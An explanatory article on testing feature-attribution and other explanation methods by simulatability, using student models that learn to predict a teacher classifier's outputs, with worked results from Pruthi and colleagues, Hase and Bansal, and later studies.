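# Testing explanations of AI models with student models instead of people

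## Why explanations are tested on models instead of people

A machine-learning model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, or loan applicants into good and bad risks, gives an answer without reasons. Explanation methods are meant to supply the reasons afterwards. One way to judge an explanation is by whether it improves simulatability, which is how well a person or another model can predict the original model's outputs. Researchers first ran this test on people. In the automated version, a second model learns to imitate the first, and the explanation's score is how much it improves the imitation.

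Most of this research deals with three formats of explanation. A feature attribution scores or highlights the parts of the input said to have influenced the output, such as the words "poorly acted" in a review that the model classified as negative. A rationale gives the reasons in ordinary language, and a language model now usually writes it. A concept explanation describes the model's internal features as human-readable concepts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a classifier that predicts occupations, where the concept that counts towards "dentist" is described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified".

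### Methods that disagree

There are many explanation methods, and they give different answers about the same prediction. Two of the best known are LIME and integrated gradients. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), removes random parts of an input, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way.

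*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used two popular explanation methods on the same decisions of a sentiment classifier, then compared the top 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each method picked out. The overlap was 0.16, only a little better than the 0.10 from picking tokens at random. Of the seven methods compared, the closest pair, integrated gradients and a related method called layer conductance, shared just under half of their tokens. No other pair had an overlap above 0.30.

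For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work, and 21 of them had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The team also measured how much six methods disagreed. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same rank. On images, LIME and a similar method, KernelSHAP, ranked large patches almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. When the team showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or came from people who did not know how to choose.

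None of this shows that any of the methods is wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that much of the disagreement comes from methods computing different quantities, since each method requires choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, so it outputs 0 on the baseline (0, 0) and 1 on the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the first number with the whole change, because it is the smaller one all the way along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Another method switches the numbers on one at a time, in both orders, and averages the results, which gives each number half the credit. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

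*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that people often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility, which is how convincing or natural it looks to people. However carefully they read, people can judge only an explanation's plausibility, because anyone who knew enough about the model to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. In the paper's worst case, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. People can also reject a faithful explanation because it looks wrong. For example, if a method highlights the leaf in a photograph of a butterfly, the model may really have used the leaf.

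Researchers can test faithfulness without asking for anyone's opinion, but each method relies on an assumption. A common test erases the highlighted words and checks whether the model's output changes. But a review with its key words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output could change for that reason alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, which researchers approach through proxies whose results can vary by task or model.

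### The admissions committee

The simulation test judges an explanation by how much it helps someone predict decisions. Pruthi and colleagues introduce it with the example of an applicant who wants to know how a graduate admissions committee decides. She studies past applications and their outcomes, then tries to predict the outcomes of new ones. If the committee had also given its reasons for each past decision, and those reasons were good, she should predict better than she would from the applications and outcomes alone. The size of the improvement measures how much the reasons helped her. A form letter ("We received far too many applications") would not improve her predictions.

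In the automated test, the committee is the teacher, the model whose decisions need explaining. The applicant is the student, a model that learns to predict the teacher's outputs, either by training or from examples in a prompt. The test also requires a control student, which learns in the same way from the same past decisions but never sees the explanations. The explanation's score is, roughly, how much more often the student matches the teacher than the control student does on inputs new to both.

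A student's prediction is correct if it matches what the teacher did. If the committee turns down a brilliant candidate, a student who predicted an offer is wrong. The true answer to the underlying task doesn't affect the score, so the test measures understanding of the model rather than of film reviews or dentists.

Pruthi and colleagues provide the reasons only with the past decisions, not with the new applications, because the reasons for a new decision would make it easy to guess. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) compares this setup to scaffolding in the classroom, the support a teacher gives to help a pupil learn. Better scaffolding should help the pupil learn more.

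*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the student predicts the model's output on a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the student sees the model's output and explanation for one input, then predicts what the model will do when that input is edited. Both go back to a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who had human subjects in mind.

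An explanation can help someone predict a model without being faithful to how the model reasons. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of test to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is easy to doubt that matching predictions imply matching reasoning. An applicant might predict a committee's decisions very well by noticing that it admits people from certain universities, when the committee actually goes by recommendation letters and the strong letters happen to come from those universities. An explanation that taught her this pattern would earn a good score, even though it gave her a false belief about how the committee decides.

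### Why not people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the test on people with more controls than anyone before them, and their study shows why the next researchers looked for a substitute. They paid 32 undergraduates, each with at least one course in computer science or statistics, $15 an hour to take part in person. In the forward test a participant studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. The participant next went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and finally predicted the same new inputs again. (Pruthi and colleagues give "16 or 32" as the number of training examples, but it was the number of test items.)

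Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses across five explanation methods, two kinds of data and both forms of simulation. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 points when the model predicted income from a table of personal records. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case helped in the counterfactual tests. Few other effects were clear. It is hard to tell whether the explanations failed to help elsewhere, because the 95% margins of error on each method's effect were roughly 9 to 13 points either way when they grouped the results by kind of data. For example, the similar-case explanations raised accuracy on film reviews by 3.7 points, which could easily have been chance.

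Adding participants reduces sampling error slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. Cutting the margin of error from 9 points to 1 would take about 80 times as many responses, or more than 170,000. Pruthi and colleagues also point out that these studies are expensive, and that it is hard to recruit people for unusually long tasks and keep them to the end. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants left before finishing.

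Sixteen examples are also very few for learning how a neural network behaves, with or without explanations. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the examples while predicting, and some participants said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. A null result under those conditions could mean that the explanations carried no information, or that participants could not remember 16 of them.

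People also bring their own knowledge and preconceptions to the task. Anyone can tell whether a film review is favourable, and the sentiment classifier in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments was right 93.5% of the time, so a person who ignored the model and just judged the reviews would match it on nearly every item. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by choosing test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, which lowers the score for guessing the true answer to 50%. People may still guess the true answer out of habit, even though it no longer helps their score. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that preconceptions make it harder to simulate a model, and that they bias some people more than others, which would add noise to an already noisy measurement.

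Asking people which explanations they find good would be much cheaper. Hase and Bansal tried this with a seven-point scale and found no evidence that the ratings predicted who would get the answer right. For text, moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. They note that this doesn't prove there is no relationship.

Other studies had similarly disappointing results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study in which highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about images. Pruthi and colleagues' own trial with 30 crowdworkers found no significant differences between explanation methods.

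A student model gets around most of this. Pruthi and colleagues trained theirs on as many as 8,000 reviews for the sentiment task and 16,000 examples for question answering. On the sentiment task, students that learned with explanations often differed from the control student by a statistically significant margin. A model also makes a better control. An experimenter can train it twice from the same starting point, once with explanations and once without, and nobody can do that with an undergraduate. By the time Hase and Bansal's participants saw any explanations they had already studied the same 16 examples once, so part of any improvement might come from the second look. (Hase and Bansal credit the explanations alone.)

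Large language models have since made it even easier to replace people with student models. An LLM simulator is a student that learns only from its prompt, with no change to its weights, so it can take the test much as a person would, using a few examples and their explanations. Poché and colleagues justify using one on the familiar grounds that studies with people are expensive and don't scale.

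Replacing people with student models leaves two questions open. The first is whether the score measures the explanation at all. A student might do well because the explanation gives away the answer, or because the student could already do the task and hardly needed to learn anything about the teacher. When Poché and colleagues gave explanations to LLM simulators, the predictions changed only slightly. The explanations may have contained little useful information, or the simulators may not have been using them.

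It is also unclear whether the score carries over to people. A network adjusts its weights over thousands of highlighted reviews, while a doctor looks at one flagged symptom and decides whether to trust a diagnosis. I see nothing in the method that guarantees an explanation that helps the network will also help the doctor. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over a varied set of student models and, where possible, checking the explanations with the people who will use them.

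## How a student's score is defined and computed

Pruthi and colleagues defined the score, and their film-review experiment shows how it works. The teacher in that experiment is BERT-base, a language model from 2018 that they trained to label reviews from the website IMDb as positive or negative. Scoring one explanation method takes five steps:

1. Collect a sample of reviews that the teacher never saw during its own training.
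2. Run the teacher on each review and record its output. The student will learn these outputs, not the true labels.
3. Run the explanation method on each decision and attach the result to the review. In this experiment an explanation is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every token that the method ranks in the top 10%.
4. Train one student on the reviews, outputs and explanations. Train a control student on the same reviews and outputs without the explanations.
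5. Show both students new reviews, with no explanations, and count how often each student gives the same output as the teacher.

The 10% rule gives every method the same number of highlights, so no method can score well by highlighting more text.

Simulation accuracy is the share of new reviews on which a student agrees with the teacher. If $T(x)$ is the teacher's output on review $x$, $S(x)$ is the student's, and there are $m$ new reviews, then

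$$A(S,T)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[S(x_i)=T(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't. Simulation gain is the difference between the student that learned with explanations, $S_E$, and the control student, $S_0$:

$$\text{gain}=A(S_E,T)-A(S_0,T)$$

A gain of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means the student did worse with them. When the teacher's output isn't a label, other measures replace simulation accuracy. For question answering, where the output is a phrase, Pruthi and colleagues use an F1 score, which gives partial credit when the student's answer shares some words with the teacher's. For a teacher that grades translations on a continuous scale, Fernandes and colleagues use the correlation between the student's grades and the teacher's.

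Under this definition, an "explanation" that listed every weight in the teacher's network would let a student copy the teacher and score perfectly, although no person could learn anything from it. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words. They also use some students with a different architecture from the teacher's, so copied weights would not fit.

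In step 5 neither student sees an explanation, so access is train-only. Some studies instead allow test-time access. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the student that learned with explanations also receives them for the test inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation via Attention-Guided Knowledge Distillation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) feed the teacher's attribution maps directly into the attention of a student that learns to translate, during both training and testing. In part of their work they compute the maps from the correct translation, which gives the student indirect access to the text it should produce. They therefore treat the results as a comparison between attribution methods, not as a measure of how well the student translates.

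### Learning from explanations that are absent at test time

Under train-only access the two students receive identical inputs in the test, so any difference between them must come from what training did to their weights. In 2021, a year after their experiment with undergraduates, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, described three ways for an explanation to affect a model. It can be an input, which the model reads before answering. It can be a target, which the model learns to produce. Or it can act as a prior, which makes some settings of the weights more likely than others before the model has seen any data. They write learning as a search for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

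$$p(\theta\mid X,Y)\propto p(Y\mid X,\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs and $Y$ the set of outputs to learn. The factor $p(Y\mid X,\theta)$ is high when the weights reproduce the outputs, and a target adds something to $Y$. The factor $p(\theta)$ is the prior.

A teacher can often give a student the same information through either its training data or its starting assumptions. If the student is fitting a straight line to some points, for example, the teacher can get it to learn a particular slope by adding one suitably chosen point or by changing its starting assumption about the slope. Hase and Bansal use this example to show that the two methods can produce the same result. Once training ends, the student no longer needs the extra point or the changed assumption.

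In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), agents learned from explanations that they had to produce as targets. They did worse when they also received the explanations as inputs, presumably because they could then copy the explanation from input to output without learning the task.

Pruthi and colleagues' first method, attention regularisation, works as a prior. A transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and today's large language models, processes a text by repeatedly mixing information between tokens. Attention weights set the proportions of the mix: for each token, they determine how much it draws on every other token, and they add up to one. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input and bases its classification on that marker. So the marker's attention in the last layer gives a rough picture of which words feed into the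 decision. Attention regularisation adds a penalty to the student's training loss when this attention departs from the explanation's highlights:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on the teacher's outputs}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}}\,\|\,\alpha_{\text{student}})$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the student's attention and $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$ is a target that divides nearly all the attention equally among the highlighted tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the highlights count relative to the outputs.

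For example, if a review has 200 tokens and 20 are highlighted, a student that spreads its attention evenly over the review puts 10% of it on the highlights, and the KL term is about 2.3. If the student puts half its attention on the highlights, spread evenly among them, the term falls to about 0.7. It reaches zero only when the student puts all its attention on the highlights.

Training reduces the penalty by changing the weights that produce the student's attention, and the student uses those same weights on all later reviews. If the highlights often fell on phrases like "poorly acted", the student should attend to similar phrases in reviews without highlights.

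This kind of penalty is intended to make a classifier rely more on the highlighted words. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested whether it does. They used human highlights and true labels, but the penalty worked in much the same way. After training, the match between the last layer's attention and the human highlights rose from 35.6 to 78.6, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. They then measured what the classifier relied on with five other attribution methods. The largest change was from 59.0 to 64.5, and the other four scores barely changed. They conclude that the last layer had adapted to satisfy the penalty, while the layers below, which the penalty doesn't reach, kept using other words.

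The classifiers nevertheless did slightly better, on average, on reviews from sources they had not trained on, so a student may gain from the highlights without relying on them. Ferreira and colleagues forced a real change by penalising a measure of attention that runs through all the layers and requiring a close match, but the classifier's F1 score on film reviews fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

### Predicting the highlights

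Pruthi and colleagues' second method, multitask learning, uses the explanation as a target. The student has to predict the teacher's output and also which tokens the explanation highlights. Its loss adds the two tasks together:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{i}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\log p(e_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the teacher's output on review $x_i$ and $e_i$ is the row of highlights. One network does most of the work for both tasks, with a small separate component for each at the end. If the network has to notice harsh criticism in order to predict the highlights, it can use the same ability to predict the output. In the test, the experimenter ignores the predicted highlights and looks only at the predicted output. Highlights that had nothing to do with the decision should bring no benefit.

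Multitask learning also suits students that have no attention to regularise, such as a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in order from both ends. But it needs more data, because the student has to learn to predict highlights before that skill can help it with anything else. Pruthi and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews that people had labelled and highlighted, so the "teacher" was human. With 600 examples, the control student reached 75.5%, attention regularisation 81.5% and multitask learning 75.2%. With 1,200 examples, multitask learning beat the control student, 82.5% to 81.1%, but still trailed attention regularisation at 84.0%.

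Pruthi and colleagues used the same human highlights to check that worse explanations get lower scores. They removed highlights at random, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and trained a new student with attention regularisation each time. The students' accuracy fell as more highlights were removed, with a correlation of −0.72. They acknowledge that missing highlights are only one way an explanation can be bad.

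Question answering needs a richer kind of explanation. One question in their data is "who plays mabel 's voice on gravity falls", and the passage is a short biography of the actress Kristen Schaal. The explanation pairs phrases that refer to the same thing, so "mabel" in the question goes with "Mabel Pines" in the passage. Turning the explanation into a row of ones and zeros would keep the important words but lose the pairing. Pruthi and colleagues therefore add a third method, the attention alignment loss:

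$$-\lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{k}\alpha_{\text{student}}[\phi_k\to\pi_k]\Big)$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a phrase in the question, $\pi_k$ is the passage phrase paired with it, $|e|$ is the number of pairs, and the term in the sum is the student's average attention from one to the other. The loss falls as that attention grows. With 500 examples and human-written explanations, the control student had an F1 score of 28.9. Attention regularisation, which used only the highlights, raised it to 31.2, and the alignment loss raised it to 37.3. Both methods used the same explanations, but the gain was more than three times as large when the student could use the pairing.

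A student that generates text can learn to write the explanation instead of marking words. Hase and Bansal noted in 2021 that several teams had tried this with explanations written by people and had found no improvement on the underlying task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* gives a more recent result for simulation, using explanations from the teachers themselves. The student, a language model with three billion parameters, learns to answer questions about Wikipedia passages as a larger model would. Both versions of the student write an answer and some reasoning, so output format can't explain any difference between them. Training corrects only the answer for the control student, but both the answer and the reasoning for the other. The gain was 15.3 points when the teacher was Llama-3-8B and the explanation was its step-by-step reasoning, and 3.3 points with Mistral-7B as the teacher.

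### Reading a learning curve

In the film-review experiment, one of the seven explanation methods highlights the words that receive most of the teacher's attention. The figures below are simulation accuracies for a BERT-base student that was given the explanations through attention regularisation. Pruthi and colleagues also ran the control student on larger samples.

| Training examples | Control student | With attention explanations |
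|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| 4,000 | 93.6% | |
| 8,000 | 94.9% | |

The simulation gain is 2.4 points at 1,000 examples and 2.6 points at 2,000, and both differences are statistically significant. The control student already agrees with the teacher on most reviews, so there is little left to improve. At 2,000 examples it disagrees on 7.4% of reviews, and the explanations reduce this to 4.8%, which removes about 35% of the disagreements.

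Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this second reading as their main measure, which they call normalised simulatability gain:

$$\frac{A(S_E,T)-A(S_0,T)}{1-A(S_0,T)}$$

One study tested 18 language models that explained their own decisions, and found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% after normalising. Its predictors read the explanations in a prompt and weren't trained on the teacher, so these results aren't directly comparable with the 35% in the film-review example. Normalising magnifies errors when the control student is already close to the teacher, because it divides by a small number. In that example, an error of half a point in the gain would move the 35% by about seven percentage points.

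The table also shows how many examples the explanations replace. Training on 1,000 examples with explanations produces a slightly better student (93.9%) than training on 4,000 without them (93.6%), and 2,000 with explanations slightly beat 8,000 without (95.2% against 94.9%). In both cases the explanations reduced the data needed by about three-quarters. The 0.3-point margins are too small to support a more exact estimate, but the reduction is large either way. It looks much larger than the gain in points because the control student improves slowly, by only 1.0 to 1.3 points with each doubling of its data.

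This reading is the easiest to apply to people. Someone who wants to understand a loan model may see a few dozen of its decisions, but never 8,000. How much they can learn from a small sample therefore matters most, and a gain measured on a large sample could miss most of the benefit.

### How the gain changes with more data

In the film-review example, the gain hardly changed between 1,000 and 2,000 examples. In other experiments, it shrank steadily as the number of examples grew. With human highlights on film reviews and attention regularisation, the gain was 6.0 points at 600 examples, 4.1 at 900 and 2.9 at 1,200. For question answering with a model as the teacher, the gain from the alignment loss was 7.9 points at 250 examples and 2.9 at 4,000, and it had disappeared by 16,000.

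The main reason is that the teacher's outputs also contain information about how it decides. Suppose a student has seen the word "predictable" in three reviews that the teacher called negative. Those reviews contain hundreds of other words, so the student can't tell whether "predictable" affected the teacher's decisions. A highlight could show this immediately. After several thousand reviews, the student has seen the word in many contexts and can work out its effect from the outputs alone, so the highlight adds little.

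A better control student also leaves less room for improvement. If it agrees with the teacher on 94.9% of reviews, explanations can add at most 5.1 points. Normalising corrects for this, but the gain still shrinks in the human-highlight experiment. The explanations removed about 24% of the disagreements at 600 examples and 15% at 1,200, so limited room can't fully explain the decline.

Gains can also grow with more data, at least at first. Fernandes and colleagues repeated the IMDb test with a small model called ELECTRA and took the median of five students in each condition. With explanations from the attention in the teacher's last layer, the gain was −0.8 points at 500 examples, −0.3 at 1,000 and +6.6 at 2,000. A likely reason is that the student first has to learn to match the explanations, an extra demand like the one that slows down multitask learning, and with very few examples this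 may hurt more than it helps. Stopping at 1,000 examples would have made these explanations look slightly harmful.

Readers can conclude very little from a gain reported without the number of examples the student had. A gain of zero could mean that the explanations contain nothing useful, that the student had too few examples to learn from them, or that it had so many that it no longer needed the explanations.

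### Averaging over students

The type of student and the learning method also affect the gain. With 4,000 examples and multitask learning, the teacher's attention explanations raised the accuracy of a plain BiLSTM by 7.0 points and that of BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, by 1.7 points. Randomly chosen highlights raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 4.7 points, so its 7.0-point gain isn't all due to the content of the explanations.

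A student's score also depends on choices within the learning method. Fernandes and colleagues gave the explanation penalty a weight of 5 for attention explanations and 0.2 for explanations based on gradients (how sensitive the output is to each token), because smaller weights worked better for the gradient methods. Using the same weight for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

The sign of the result can differ between learning methods. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* scored the same kinds of explanation with a trained student and with GPT-5-mini, which read them in a prompt. With Llama-3-8B as the teacher, GPT-5-mini gained 16.9 points from explanations that quote the sentence that most influenced the teacher's answer, while the trained student lost 1.0. However, the tests differed in more than the learning method. GPT-5-mini's prompt contained the questions and the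 teacher's earlier answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence could give it facts that the trained student could already read in the passage.

So there is no single number that measures how good an explanation is. Each gain belongs to a combination of teacher, explanation, student, learning method and sample size. Pruthi and colleagues' answer is to treat the student as a random draw from a population of possible students and to average the gain over that population and over sample sizes:

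$$\text{expected gain}=\mathbb{E}_{S,n}\big[A(S_{E,n},T)-A(S_{0,n},T)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. In practice they use four students, two based on BERT and two BiLSTMs, with two sample sizes for each learning method. Mayne and colleagues do something similar when they average over five predictor models. The five students that Fernandes and colleagues train in each condition differ only in their random starting conditions, so they show how much luck affects the result but not how it would change with a different kind of student.

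Nobody has established which students the population should include, and there is no neutral mix to compare against. Adding more BiLSTMs would raise the average for explanations that help BiLSTMs. This may not matter much for comparing explanation methods, provided that different students rank the methods similarly. The average is harder to defend as a measure of the size of the gain. For ELECTRA with last-layer attention, the gains at the three sample sizes were −0.8, −0.3 and +6.6 points, and their average of about +1.8 isn't close to any of them. With separate curves, a reader can look up the gain at the sample size that matters to them, which they can't recover from the average.

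## Which explanations teach students best, and whether students agree

### A check with human explanations

A ranking of explanation methods means little if students can't learn from good explanations. Pruthi and colleagues tested this with explanations made by people, which they assumed were good, and students learned from them on both film reviews and question answering. Even with all 2,500 available question-answering examples, phrase pairings made by people raised the F1 score by 5 points, from 49.0 to 54.0.

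Multitask learning gained almost nothing from the same 2,500 examples. It reached 49.2, while attention regularisation reached 52.6 from the same highlighted words. The highlights contained useful information that multitask learning failed to extract. An experimenter who had tried only that method would have concluded that the human explanations did not help.

Randomly deleting highlights gave a correlation of −0.72 between the amount deleted and the student's performance. Its square is 0.52, so a straight-line relationship with the amount deleted accounts for about half of the variation in performance. That is enough to tell intact highlights from badly damaged ones, but probably not to separate two methods of similar quality.

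These experiments show only that students learn more from informative highlights. They can't test whether a high score means a faithful explanation, because the labels also came from people and there was no model whose reasoning the highlights could misrepresent.

### Seven attribution methods on one classifier

The main comparison covered seven attribution methods, with the BERT sentiment classifier as the teacher. Four are LIME, integrated gradients, layer conductance and the teacher's attention. Gradient norm measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in each token. Gradient × input multiplies that sensitivity by the numbers that represent the token. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the review with its activity on a blank reference input and traces the difference back to the tokens.

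The students were BERT-base, BERT-large, a plain BiLSTM and a BiLSTM with an added attention layer. The three students with attention learned by both attention regularisation and multitask learning, and the plain BiLSTM learned only by multitask learning, which makes seven combinations of student and method. Attention regularisation used 1,000 and 2,000 examples, and multitask learning used 4,000 and 8,000.

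The table shows simulation gains in percentage points for four of these set-ups. The first three columns are for attention regularisation with 2,000 examples, and the fourth is for multitask learning with 4,000. The last column shows each method's average rank over all seven combinations. Ranks run from 1 to 10 because Pruthi and colleagues also ranked three controls: no highlights, random highlights, and highlights that only encode the teacher's answer.

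| Highlights from | BERT-base | BERT-large | BiLSTM with attention | Plain BiLSTM | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +2.6 | +2.4 | +2.5 | +7.0 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.0 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +7.7 | 2.5 |
| Layer conductance | +0.9 | +1.1 | +3.4 | +8.4 | 3.2 |
| DeepLIFT | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +3.7 | 5.3 |
| LIME | 0.0 | +0.1 | +1.6 | +6.0 | 5.7 |
| Gradient norm | −0.2 | +0.1 | +1.8 | +6.2 | 5.9 |
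| Gradient × input | −0.4 | +0.7 | +1.7 | +5.9 | 6.3 |
| Random choice | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +4.7 | 7.4 |

Attention explanations taught students best overall, followed by integrated gradients and layer conductance. LIME and the two simple gradient methods did poorly. With the BERT-base student and 2,000 examples, none of those three did better than giving the student no explanation.

Attention explanations ranked first, but they may have had an unfair advantage, because attention regularisation trains the student's attention to match the explanation. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention explanations also helped under multitask learning, even with the plain BiLSTM, which has no attention. This is good evidence that the gains are not purely an artefact of the learning method, but the size of attention's lead does depend on the student. Among the BERT students, attention came first in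 every combination. Among the BiLSTMs, it was roughly level with integrated gradients and layer conductance, and with the plain BiLSTM it came third at 4,000 examples and first at 8,000. The teacher is also a BERT model, so part of the lead may come from students that resemble the teacher and can easily copy its attention.

The random control matters most for the plain BiLSTM. DeepLIFT's highlights improved this student by 3.7 points, but random highlights improved it more, perhaps because any extra task made it less prone to memorise its training reviews.

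Pruthi and colleagues then varied the share of tokens that each method could highlight, from 5% to 40%, using BERT-base students and 2,000 examples. Attention always ranked first. They report that integrated gradients stayed second, but this holds only under attention regularisation. Under multitask learning, it ranked second up to 20%, but at 40% it fell behind gradient norm and layer conductance, and its student reached 92.1%, slightly below the control student's 92.6%.

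They also tested a question-answering teacher, a version of BERT called SpanBERT that another team had trained to answer questions and produce phrase pairings at the same time. Its pairings helped students that had few examples, but this test used only one kind of explanation, so it can't show how the seven methods would rank on question answering.

### How far the students agree

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how similar two rankings are. It looks at every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, when there are no ties,

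$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings have a τ of −1, and unrelated rankings have a τ near 0. Ten items make 45 pairs, so two rankings that agree on 36 pairs and disagree on 9 have a τ of 0.6.

| Rankings compared | Average τ | Pairs in the same order, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Same student, two learning methods | 0.64 | 82% |
| Different students, attention regularisation | 0.65 | 83% |
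| Different students, multitask learning | 0.47 | 74% |
| All combinations of student and learning method | 0.52 | 76% |
| Same type of student, different training settings | 0.95 | 98% |
| Student scores and two erasure-based scores | 0.39 | 70% |

The figure of 0.64 is an average over three students, and the agreement between the two learning methods varied widely among them. The two methods gave nearly the same ranking for the BiLSTM with attention (0.89), but agreement was lower for BERT-large (0.69) and much lower for BERT-base (0.35). For example, DeepLIFT had an average rank of 4.0 when BERT-base learned by attention regularisation and 9.5 when it learned by multitask learning.

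These figures also appear to include the three controls. The controls usually rank near the bottom, which raises the agreement between students but doesn't help anyone choose between real methods. For the seven real methods alone, the published ranks give an average τ of about 0.57 instead of 0.64.

Agreement between different students was weakest under multitask learning, with a low of 0.28 between BERT-large and the plain BiLSTM. The evidence therefore supports only a coarse ranking, in which attention, integrated gradients and layer conductance usually beat the other four. With BERT-base as the student, for example, the order of LIME and DeepLIFT reverses between the two learning methods.

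All of these rankings also concern one classifier of film reviews. A high τ means that the conclusion would hold for a different student, but it doesn't show whether it would hold for a different teacher or task. Students could agree because some kinds of highlight are easier for any network to learn, even if the teacher didn't rely on the highlighted words.

The most impressive figure, a τ of 0.95, is hard to reconcile with the data behind it. Pruthi and colleagues trained BiLSTMs with attention under their original settings and four random combinations of network size, batch size and learning rate. A τ of 0.95 would mean that the five rankings were almost identical, but in the published ranks, layer conductance comes first under one combination and ties for fourth with LIME under another. The average τ computed from those ranks is about 0.7. The 0.95 may be a mistake, or it may come from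 a calculation they don't describe. An average of 0.7 would still be fairly good agreement, but not enough to justify ignoring the training settings.

The last row of the table compares the student scores with two older scores that don't use a student. Sufficiency measures how much the teacher's output falls when it is given only the highlighted words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when those words are removed, so higher is better. LIME scored best on both, although it was among the weakest methods for teaching students. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME learning from reviews with words removed, which is also how both scores test the teacher.

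This disagreement can't settle which measure is right, but it does show that one kind of score can't replace the other. The two erasure scores agree only moderately (0.61), and the correlation between student scores and sufficiency ranges from −0.06 for BERT-large to 0.76 for the plain BiLSTM.

### When integrated gradients made students worse

Integrated gradients ranked second in the original comparison. Two years later, Fernandes and colleagues repeated the film-review test with ELECTRA as both teacher and student. Students that learned from integrated gradients matched the teacher more often than the control students did with 500 examples (82.99% of reviews against 81.72%), but less often with 1,000 (81.79% against 83.44%) and slightly less often with 2,000.

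The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which could be responsible. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the lack of a cut-off in their experiment. Pruthi's team kept only the top 10% of tokens, whereas Fernandes's team used all the scores and applied a softmax, which converts them into positive shares that add up to one. If the scores are small, the shares are almost equal. For example, if a review's tokens score between −0.05 and 0.05, the highest-scoring token gets a share only about 11% larger than the lowest. A student that tries to match those shares learns to spread its attention almost evenly, which could well be worse than no guidance. Keeping only the top 10% of the same scores would produce clear highlights.

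However, not every method needs the cut-off. When Pruthi and colleagues gave students the teacher's complete attention pattern instead of the top 10%, accuracy with 500 examples rose by 0.9 points. Attention weights are already proportions, so they don't need the conversion that may have flattened the integrated gradients.

To save computing time, Fernandes and colleagues also calculated integrated gradients more coarsely, using 10 steps from the blank input to the real one where the earlier team used 50. The penalty for departing from these explanations was also much weaker than for attention. Because these choices and the model all changed together, we can't tell from the results which one mattered. Researchers who report that integrated gradients teach well or badly need to say how they turned the scores into something a student could learn.

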